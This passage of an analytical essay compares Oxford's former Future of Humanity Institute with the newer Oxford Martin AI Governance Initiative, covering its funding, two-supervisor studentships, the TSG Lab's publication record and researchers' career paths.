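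In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, previously FHI's largest funder, recommended £4,251,555 over four years to create Oxford's Technical AI Governance Programme, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025). The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme* names the Department of Engineering Science as joint host and lists eight doctoral affiliates, as well as Abate, whose students had earlier held FHI affiliations.

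The rules for the studentships differ sharply from those of FHI's scholarships.

| | FHI scholarships | Technical AI governance studentships |
|---|---|---|
| Departments | 70 degree programmes across Oxford | Engineering Science and Computer Science |
| Supervision | Left to the department | One technical supervisor and one in governance, policy or law |
| Role of the centre | Money, a desk and optional mentoring | Money, help with supervision and oversight |

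The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG* sets the requirement for two supervisors. Students can apply directly to a department or through AIMS. One studentship shared with AIMS was due to start in October 2026, and the AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* names Osborne and Trager as its supervisors. The studentship's proposed topics include ways to verify how a company trained a model and ways for outsiders to audit a system without seeing private data.

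Fazl Barez leads the Initiative's technical work. His Technical Safety and Governance Lab (TSG Lab) is in Information Engineering, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez*, so the technical researchers have a base in a science department. Trager is also one of the lab's principal investigators. Barez is also affiliated with CSER, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez*, so a search for joint papers could pick up his work for Cambridge.

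TSG Lab's early output looks substantial, with 42 publications listed from January 2025 to March 2026. About eight have titles about policy or institutions, such as "Token Taxes", and most of the others are about how language models work, fail or respond to tests. The lab's list includes four of the eight recent publications on the Martin School's page for the Initiative. One of the four is "AutoControl Arena", which is about building test environments for risky AI behaviour.

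Not all 42 papers came out of the new programme. Seven are dated in or before the month of the grant, and researchers must have begun some of the others before it. The full list goes back to 2022 and includes "Sleeper Agents", which Anthropic led. The list gives no affiliations, so the number of joint papers is still unknown.

The Initiative also produces the kind of broad report that FHI and the Cambridge centres wrote together in 2018. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) has 29 authors, with Trager listed last. Such reports show a wide network, but they aren't technical papers.

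Several things changed between FHI and the Initiative, including the host, the leadership and the rules on supervision, and AI safety was far more respectable by 2025. One case isn't enough to establish how much each change mattered, but it weakens some of the explanations for FHI's isolation. Governance comes first in the Initiative's name, yet two science departments supervise its students, so a focus on governance needn't keep engineers away. Oxford's pay and academic rewards didn't prevent the arrangement either.

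The explanation that best fits Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley is whether each had a senior machine learning researcher who studied safety and had students to work on it. FHI lacked such a person, probably partly because of the Faculty's hiring rules and FHI's own preference for strategy. DeepMind's role remains a plausible explanation only for the choice of partners from 2016 onwards. Scepticism mattered mainly before 2016, and the freeze mattered only from 2020.

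### Ties through people

Some people would say that joint papers are the wrong thing to count. FHI wanted to start new fields and hand them on, and by that standard its success lies in what its people did next. Ough writes that it produced a generation of researchers and leaders who now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Several of its junior researchers were also seconded to government.

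There is good evidence that FHI's contact with technical researchers went further than author lists show. Sandberg's report includes a photograph of an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018, attended by Skalse and Leike, among others. Four years later, Skalse was first author of the paper on reward hacking, which names no centre. The staff list of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes Dafoe, Garfinkel, Mindermann and the philosopher Toby Ord, all of whom had worked at FHI, so some former FHI staff have continued to pursue its interests at a body with much stronger links to Engineering.

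The movement of researchers from FHI to OpenAI and Anthropic is a strong reason not to judge FHI's influence by its joint papers. It is much weaker evidence of ties with British departments, because a researcher who leaves for a company strengthens FHI's link with that company and is no longer available to write papers with colleagues in Oxford.

It is also hard to know how much FHI changed these careers. It chose people who already cared about the future of AI, and some of them would have worked on safety without it. A fair test would compare the share of FHI's scholarship winners who went on to technical safety research with the share among students it narrowly rejected. FHI's selection records would make that possible, if Oxford has kept them.
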